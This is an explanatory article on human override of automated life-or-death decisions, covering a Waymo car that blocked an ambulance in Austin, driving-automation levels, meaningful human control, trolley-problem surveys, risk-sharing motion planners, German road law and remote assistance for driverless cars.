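# Who may override an AI decision about a person's survival: driverless cars, medical algorithms and emergency control

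## What does it mean for a machine to decide whether someone lives, and what is an override?

Automated systems now make or shape decisions that a person's survival can depend on. Software drives taxis with nobody at the wheel, brakes a car when the driver fails to, and ranks patients for scarce treatment. An override occurs when a person or another system stops, changes or replaces such a decision. In the reverse case, called automatic intervention, the system acts against the person in control or in their place.

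To say that a machine decides something means only that its output settles what happens next unless somebody steps in. A hospital program may estimate a patient's chance of dying, while a car planning a U-turn makes no such estimate, even though someone's life can depend on where it stops.

Early on Sunday 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured fifteen others at a bar in Austin, Texas. A driverless taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was picking up a passenger nearby. It began a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer arrived about thirty seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists. About thirty seconds later he was in the front seat. Still in contact with the company,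 he took nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had meanwhile taken another route, and the local emergency medical service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the blockage had no significant effect on patient care.

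Several people had reason to move that car. Bystanders stood next to it and shouted at it to go, and one man suggested getting in. The ambulance crew had patients to reach and chose to drive round it. Waymo's remote assistants, some 8,500 miles away in the Philippines, send a car guidance when it signals for help but do not steer it. The officer was able to move it because Waymo had set up a way for police to get in and drive. A road safety campaigner told the Tribune that this did not exist four years earlier.

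Driverless cars had caused trouble in Austin before the mass shooting. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that the city had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024 and deemed about a third of them safety issues. This is a count of reported incidents, so it gives no rate. Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports that by July the US road safety regulator saw a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (the police, firefighters, paramedics and others who arrive first at an emergency).

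### Acting, advising and setting a default

The Austin car acted alone. No person approved the U-turn before the car attempted it.

Much medical software, by contrast, advises a person, who then makes the decision. This is usually called decision support, and Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes its purpose as strengthening human judgment rather than replacing it, as other systems do. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of a program that predicts safety risks to patients in a clinical trial. A researcher weighs the prediction against the overall balance of risk and benefit, then approves, modifies or rejects the program's recommendation.

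A machine can also set a default, an outcome that holds unless someone objects. Aircraft carry collision avoidance systems that make them swerve away from each other. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that pilots defer to the system in split-second emergencies as a matter of policy, but can override it, for instance when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding that plane's system. An insurer's automated denial of coverage is also a default, because it stands until the patient or the doctor contests it.

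A system's official role can differ from its role in practice. Advice becomes the default decision when the person receiving it has forty patients waiting and no time to form a separate view. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, has the same effect. A hospital can therefore sincerely describe a tool as advisory even though staff almost never depart from the tool's recommendations.

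### Who has to be ready to drive

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the job each level leaves to the human, which is what matters for overrides. Up to level 2, a person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even while the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the person, called the fallback user, may stop watching but must resume driving when the system signals them to. According to the trade site Inside Autonomous Vehicles, the fallback user may get at least a few seconds to prepare. At levels 4 and 5, the vehicle never needs a user to take over.

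Emergency braking does not have its own level of driving automation. SAE International (2016) explained in an earlier edition of its standard that such interventions are momentary and do not change the driver's role. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), says that a car at any level may have crash-avoidance features, and that from level 3 upward they are part of the automated driving system (ADS). A hard stop is therefore an automatic intervention against the driver in an ordinary car, but part of the car's own driving in a robotaxi.

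In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from features that do not. Both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place once it leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, according to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The resulting state, usually a controlled stop, is called the mitigated risk condition. Stopping protects the people in the car and those just around it, but it doesn't help a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the car.

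The forum also amended about ninety older regulations so that they still apply to vehicles with an ADS, including vehicles without traditional driver controls. A rescuer could not get into a vehicle without those controls and drive it away. The Austin officer could move the Waymo only because it still had controls for a human driver.

### What an override can do

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists three points at which a person can influence a system: during operation, after a faulty decision, and when someone adjusts its parameters. Survival cases need a slightly finer division, because overrides differ in what they require of the person and how many cases they affect.

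The simplest override is to stop the system. A stop button suits a factory robot because using it takes almost no skill, but it only helps where standing still is safe. In Austin, the problem was that the car had already stopped. Taking over control goes further, because the person then has to do the machine's job. They need working controls and must understand the situation well enough to do the job better. A veto rejects a single output and leaves the system running, as when a doctor rejects one recommendation but still uses the program for the next patient.

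People can also change the rules in advance, which affects every later case, but far fewer people have the power to do this. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017, so Austin could not write its own rules. When the city's school district asked Waymo to suspend service during pick-up and drop-off hours because the cars kept passing stopped school buses, the company refused, a district police official told the Tribune. State regulators have more leverage. California will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than thirty minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The fines give companies a reason to make their cars easier to move.

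The last form of override is the appeal. Because it comes after the decision, it cannot undo a collision, but it can reverse a denial of treatment if the patient is still well enough to benefit.

### Authority without means, information or time

A person may have every right to override a system and still be unable to do it. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that someone overseeing a system must meet to be effective:

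1. Causal power: the person can actually change what the system does, or at least change its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies.
3. Self-control: the person can settle on an action and carry it through.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible, so that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They don't list authority separately, which seems right because formal permission has no effect by itself. It matters in practice because it often gives someone the means to act, as it did for the officer with the QR code.

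Each condition can fail separately. The Austin bystanders wanted the car gone and could see why it had to go, but had no power over it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a stop button that malfunctions. The pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 had a similar problem at Nagoya in 1994. Their autopilot had gone into a mode for abandoning the landing. They kept pushing the nose down to land, but the autopilot counteracted their inputs until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

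A person may have the power to intervene but lack the knowledge to do so correctly. In January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant had wrongly told the car it could, according to a preliminary federal report that the Tribune describes. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control by imagining someone who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

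Their list omits time because a shortage of it shows up as a lack of knowledge or power. Time still deserves separate treatment because the time available largely determines who can intervene.

| Time available | Decision | Who could intervene | Form of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Emergency braking | In practice nobody in the moment; the manufacturer and the regulator beforehand | Change of rule in advance |
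| Seconds | Handover from the ADS to a person | The fallback user, if alert | Taking over control |
| Minutes | Clearing a driverless car from an ambulance's path | A first responder; the company's remote staff | Taking over control, or new instructions to the car |
| Minutes | Triage: ranking patients when not all can be treated at once | The nurse or doctor in charge | Veto |
| Hours to days | An organ offer | The transplant team; the patient or a surrogate, who decides for a patient who cannot | Veto |
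| Days or longer | An insurer's denial of coverage | The patient or a surrogate; the treating doctor; a reviewer | Appeal |

The top row is a problem for the common proposal to give machines less authority as the stakes rise. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide alone in low-risk routine work but limit it to a supporting role in high-risk operations, where humans would make the final decision. Emergency braking has some of the highest stakes on the list and leaves no time for a human to decide. Kandikatla and Radeljić also tie the degree of oversight to risk, but they concede that human review causes delay and may hinder decisions in medical emergencies. Any workable scheme has to grade authority by time as well as by risk, and where time is shortest, people have to exercise their judgment in advance, when they design the system.

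### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to define what human authority over a machine should mean comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. It entered UN discussions the following year. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition, but most parties agree that it excludes a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, because that person is "in the loop" but controls very little.

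Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their philosophical account of "meaningful human control" on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are morally responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Extending the theory to people and machines working together gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

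The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Past success does not prove that a system meets it, because the test is whether the system would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. In Austin, the arrival of an ambulance gave everyone present an overwhelming reason to clear the road, and the car's behaviour did not change. That was a failure of tracking, at least for those minutes. Whether the whole system fails the condition is harder to say, because the condition requires responsiveness on enough occasions, and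 what counts as enough has to be settled case by case.

The reasons can come from someone outside the vehicle. Kozlovski imagines a passenger who wants to be home for a football match and does not mind rolling through a stop sign that drivers often ignore. The car should track both the passenger's destination and the traffic laws, but on the laws the legislator's reasons outrank the passenger's.

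The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe well-meaning programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and well-meaning commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case fails the condition because no one person meets both requirements.

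Naming a responsible person afterwards does not fix this. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a safety driver aboard. He argues that declaring the driver responsible would not achieve tracing, because the driver would have needed suitable training and a system built so that she could act on her responsibility. Legal labels can fall short in a similar way. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, Texas law treats the engaged ADS itself as the vehicle's operator, while citations generally go to the owner or to the company authorised to run the service. Receiving a citation does not show that the owner, or anyone at the company, understands the car.

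Neither condition requires that someone be able to override the system at the moment it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can control a system from a distance in time and space, so emergency braking could qualify if the engineers who set its thresholds understood them and accepted responsibility for the results. A system that meets both conditions is not necessarily good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. By the same reasoning, an insurer that deliberately tunes its software to refuse expensive care has that software under meaningful human control.

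Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes don't favour any one action, even after a system has identified and weighed everything relevant. The tracking condition assumes they always do. Suppose a triage program has to rank two patients, one more likely to survive with treatment and the other certain to die sooner without it. Reasonable people could weigh those facts for a long time and find that they favour neither patient. The program will still put one of them first, and making it more responsive to reasons would not help, because there is no correct answer. Someone has to choose which consideration counts for more, and in most systems they do so long before either patient arrives.

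## Do self-driving cars choose who is harmed in a crash?

A self-driving car chooses a path and a speed, which determine how much risk each person nearby bears. It estimates the chances of a collision, so it can rarely predict for certain who, if anyone, will be hurt. Much of the debate has instead been about a car that must choose between paths when it is certain who will die on each.

That case comes from philosophy. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill everyone on the track he chooses. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander who can divert the tram, and compared the bystander with someone who pushes a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Most people accept diverting the tram but not pushing the man, although both kill one person to save five.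 Thomson called the difficulty of explaining this the "trolley problem".

Foot and Thomson took the right answer in each case for granted and looked for the principle behind it, as the legal scholar Kirchmair (2023) points out in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They were not proposing rules for designing trams. German criminal lawyers were instead concerned with punishment. In 1915 Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether a court should punish the motorist for the death of the person he steers into, and answered "certainly not".

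Kohler's question arises after the crash and concerns one person who had no time to think. Kirchmair argues that people have so far accepted the course of such accidents as fate, because a reaction in a fraction of a second is not a considered decision. With self-driving cars, the question arises before any crash and for every car that runs the software, so the programmed response can be a considered decision.

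### What people say they want

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

Participants were much less keen to own such a car. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers at all costs and 19 if it would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. Most also disliked the idea of a law requiring this sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

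Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person would like others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but would prefer a protective one for themselves. They warn that a law requiring self-sacrifice could increase deaths overall if it discouraged people from buying cars that crash less often. The warning is based on answers about hypothetical purchases from people paid 25 cents to respond, and the researchers said that attitudes might change. The purchase question also applies poorly to robotaxis, because passengers don't buy the car, although they can still refuse to ride.

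The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. It shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. The scenarios vary nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
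- women or men
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- legal or illegal crossing
- staying on course or swerving

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely people were to spare a character with one feature than with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenario. The probability of sparing the young, for example, was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. People also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had only a slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

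Respondents in different countries gave these factors different weight. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a "Southern" cluster of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties, where people also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. North America and much of Europe formed the third cluster. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. These are correlations, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to know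 the causes.

### Why the dilemmas mislead

The Moral Machine experiment had to assume that the car's brakes had failed to create its dilemma. When the brakes work, slowing down usually makes a collision both less likely and less severe, whoever is in the way, so the car seldom has a reason to choose a victim. Awad and colleagues say that the frequency of real dilemmas, in which braking is not enough, is extremely hard to estimate, since drivers who die cannot report one and survivors may not realise that they faced one. They rightly argue that society needs a rule however rare these cases are. But because they are rare, a company that can improve either its braking or its rule for choosing whom to hit will save more people by improving its braking.

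The dilemmas also assume certainty. A real car has to estimate whether the shape by the kerb is a child, whether it will step out, and how badly a collision would hurt it. In the Moral Machine, the car identifies everyone correctly and every death is certain. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

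Even a perfectly realistic survey would show only what people prefer. Moral Machine users tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, which is no reason to build a car that does so. The users were also volunteers who came across a website, and Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. Kirchmair thinks it would be a mistake to ignore such surveys altogether if they show a clear tendency. He objects that simple designs leave out what puzzled Foot and Thomson, whose verdicts changed with small details even when the number of deaths stayed the same. The surveys are more useful for predicting public reaction. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, and a government that gives children no priority will need to have an explanation ready.

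These objections count against the trolley problem as a model of driving, but they do not show that driving software is free of moral choices. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room by moving towards oncoming traffic. Even when no crash is imminent, this shifts some of the risk of death from the cyclist to the passenger and the people in the oncoming cars. A manoeuvre can also make the car safer while putting other road users at greater risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises recent planning methods for counting risk only from the car's own perspective, and finds that the risk generally looks different from other road users' perspectives.

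### How a motion planner shares out risk

A self-driving car's motion planner is the part of its software that picks the path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that distributes risk by explicit rules. It generates many candidate paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into classes by how acceptable they are, scores those in the best available class and follows the one with the best score. It repeats this process at each time step.

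A person's risk on a path is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision would change the person's speed. That change equals the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used US crash records to convert these speed changes into a chance of serious injury, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

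An example with invented numbers shows why the rule for combining risks matters. A car with one passenger is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. It can make a close pass, staying in its lane, and may clip the cyclist, or make a wide pass that leaves the cyclist safe but may hit the oncoming car. Risk in the table is the expected number of serious injuries per 100,000 such passes.

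| Person | Close pass: collisions × harm | Risk | Wide pass: collisions × harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 20 × 0.6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger | 20 × 0.05 | 1 | 25 × 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 0 | 25 × 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Total | | 13 | | 15 |
| Greatest individual risk | | 12 | | 7.5 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes the close pass, because it leads to 13 injuries per 100,000 passes rather than 15. A planner that minimises the greatest individual risk takes the wide pass, because the highest risk to any one person is 7.5 per 100,000, compared with 12 for the cyclist in the close pass. Both planners have the same information, and neither choice is a mistake.

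Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles in a weighted sum:

1. The Bayes principle counts the average risk across everyone, so it favours the lowest total.
2. The equality principle counts the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
3. The maximin principle counts the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
4. The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores it entirely.

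The maximin principle ignores probability, unlike the principle of minimising the greatest individual risk. In the example, the harm is 0.6 on the close pass and 0.3 on the wide pass, so maximin would favour the wide pass even if the car clipped a cyclist only once in a billion passes. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore include an exponent that can shrink the maximin term.

The weights given to the principles can decide which pass the car chooses, and no measurement of the road can determine them. Under the first two principles alone, the close pass has an average risk of 4.3 and an average difference between people of 8, while both figures are 5 for the wide pass. With equal weights, the car chooses the wide pass because its total is lower (10 against 12.3). It chooses the close pass only if average risk counts for more than four and a half times as much as equality.

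The car could also stay behind the cyclist. The planner allows for this by setting a maximum acceptable risk. It can choose a path that exceeds the limit only if every alternative does too, so a limit of 10 in the example would rule out the close pass. Among acceptable paths, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress towards the destination, so it trades a small danger to the cyclist against the passenger's time, as human drivers do whenever they overtake. If no path is within the limit, it considers only risk.

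Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving the ethical principles equal weights. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. However, total harm to other road users in simulated crashes was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. The experiment shows that explicit rules can move risk from one group to another, but gives only weak evidence that they prevent injuries.

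### Who may set the weights

People cannot override this choice while the car is making it. German law requires a human technical supervisor for driverless cars, but nobody can consult the supervisor in the last half-second before a crash. Any human decision has to be made earlier, and Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that could make it: car buyers, manufacturers and the government.

The best-known proposal for giving it to the user is the "ethical knob", which Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor put forward in 2017. It would let the user customise the car's ethical settings. In the example above, turning the knob would change how much the passenger's 7.5 counts against the cyclist's 12. The proposal is attractive because it gives a say to the passenger, whose life the car might sacrifice, but it gives none to the cyclist. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues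 also suggest that many passengers would set the knob to protect themselves, which would reproduce the social dilemma.

A knob would also complicate blame. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chooses one version of a moral algorithm is to blame for the harm it does. The tracing condition from the debate on meaningful human control gives a partial answer. It requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, and a passenger who picks a setting labelled "balanced" without knowing the weights behind it does not meet that condition. Geisslinger and colleagues call user choice an important requirement, but they also want the weights to come from a consensus among all road users. Both are possible only if society first sets limits within which individuals may choose.

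Leaving this choice to manufacturers has a similar weakness, since their customers sit inside the car. Kirchmair cites a Mercedes representative who announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. He argues that neither companies nor private individuals may make life-or-death decisions for others outside emergencies such as self-defence, and that the law must therefore set the rule.

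Germany has gone furthest towards setting rules for these crashes. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, consumer advocates and a bishop, with members from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules. Manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, and a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. According to the report, a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. When an accident is unavoidable, the software may not distinguish people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule on age contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, which was to spare the young.

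The commission's rule forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but it also says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Kirchmair traces this tension to two arguments in the commission's report. The first, drawn from a German constitutional court ruling on hijacked aircraft, is that sacrificing innocent people for others treats them as mere instruments. The second is that a programmer, unlike a doctor ranking patients, does not know in advance who the victims will be. If the software lowers everyone's risk equally, everyone had reason to want it before the crash, including the person it later kills.

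The argument from timing is persuasive only to the extent that its premise holds, and that premise is hard to meet. In the worked example, minimising total risk places 12 of the 13 expected injuries on the cyclist. Someone who drives on some days and cycles on others might accept this. Someone who always cycles would bear the risk without sharing much of the benefit. A rule based only on totals can therefore be unfair to a whole group even when nobody has singled out a victim. The commission declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, though it thought reducing the number of deaths might be permissible when all the possible victims are already in danger.

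Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option would harm human life, it may not apply "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The act left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, but it also does not require a car to save the greater number.

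The ban on weighing personal characteristics covers only unavoidable harm to life, so it does not stop a car from slowing down because children are nearby. The transport ministry's regulation on approving and operating driverless cars, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), even requires them to adapt their speed near schools.

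The May 2026 version of that regulation also comes close to prescribing a motion planner. A car must detect other people, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks to everyone affected and choose a suitable manoeuvre. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone. If it can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it may not put the occupants' protection ahead of theirs. Kirchmair calls this last provision the "Mercedes rule".

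None of these provisions sets the weights. Both passes in the example ignore personal characteristics, and a manufacturer can defend the close pass as the one with fewer expected injuries rather than as a favour to the passenger. Manufacturers in Germany therefore still decide how to weigh equality against total harm, within limits that rule out the crudest answers. For this reason, Kirchmair thinks the act falls short of a model for other countries. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives. Kirchmair replies that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such ban, and that the state's duty to protect life may even favour saving the greater number.

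### Learning the rule from human judgments

Some researchers would rather have software learn the rule than have people write it. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a collision policy trained on human preferences. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the outcomes people prefer, and the policy learns to choose actions that score well. The evaluation used 200 collision scenarios annotated by people.

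*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) put Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 language models, the systems behind chatbots, testing most of them on 10,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. It calculated the same nine preferences as the human study and measured each model's overall distance from the human averages, where zero is a perfect match. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closest, at 0.6, while two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family were about 2.0 away. Many models had the same preferences as people but applied them far more rigidly. GPT-4 spared humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones, almost without exception.

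Larger language models match human preferences more closely, but the gap narrows slowly as size increases. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from human preferences by about 21%. Almost all of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

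The answers can also depend on details that have nothing to do with ethics. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment on a small Llama 2 model. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer. This weakens the study of 52 models, which used the same prompts as Takemoto's experiment. Wording also affects larger models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o chose to save the greater number in 99–100% of answers to a trolley dilemma after the prompt was reworded to remove confounding factors. An earlier study with a single prompt had found it less utilitarian than a reasoning model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents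 with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that some models frequently refused to answer in initial tests.

A more practical problem with approving a car's ethics in advance is that software updates can change them. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a score of −0.7. A later version scored +0.7, in favour of pedestrians, while the human average was 0.1. A regulator who had approved an early version could not have predicted from it how the later one would treat pedestrians.

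Closeness to human preferences is also a doubtful target. Later versions of GPT-3.5 gave almost no weight to age, while the human score was about 0.5. The study treats this difference as a deviation, but German law requires a car to give age no weight when deaths are unavoidable.

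## What can a remote human do when a driverless car asks for help?

Companies employ remote staff to help driverless cars in situations that the software cannot interpret on its own. In remote assistance, a staff member answers queries from the car's software or suggests a path, while the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the staff member steers and brakes the car. Most US companies say they use only remote assistance.

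### One request, step by step

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones narrow two lanes to one. Some cones are out of line and others have fallen over. The software has low confidence in its estimate of which lane is open, so the car slows down and sends its sensor data to a remote assistant.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant, or agent, then sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Many questions, such as which lane the cones are closing, need only a short answer. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

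The vehicle should stay safe even if nobody replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that a lorry would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. When an answer arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors show and can accept it, delay acting on it or refuse it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter that route. After each exchange, which typically takes seconds, the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next request. Remote assistance is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not use it for that.

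Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so the car has to detect that it needs help. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, treats this as the first serious safety concern. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a robotaxi run by Cruise that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car alerted the remote centre but pulled over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath.

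Freeway construction zones have caused a similar problem. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, lists software that recognises these zones better and more remote assistance for cars that enter one. The company began installing the update in June. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November, after three of them entered an active closure on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt. Remote assistance cannot prevent such an entry if it starts only once the car is in the closed lane.

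### Which companies allow remote driving

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with fourteen questions about their remote staff. Their replies, and the follow-up answers reported in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), give the fullest public comparison so far. Delay here means the time, in milliseconds (ms), that a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote staff's office.

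| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms to the car |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
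| Waymo | No, but some can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US; 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla wrote that its staff may take direct control of a car only after every other option has failed, and only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. This lets them move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. In China, according to Miller, Baidu's Apollo Go service and WeRide also employ remote operators who can drive the cars.

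Electrek (2026) reports that at least three Tesla robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another car hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) reports that both cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat and no passengers. The third crash happened in Houston. Without a count of remote drives, the crash rate is unknown, but these crashes show that remote operators can misjudge a car's surroundings even at very low speeds.

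Delay matters most in remote driving, because the operator reacts to a scene that has already changed. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, gave no figure for its delay.

Waymo's 2 mph tool belongs to its event response team, senior agents based in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, an agent can prompt it to creep forward a short distance, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo did not build it for a car standing sideways across a city street, as in the Austin shooting.

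### What the companies would not disclose

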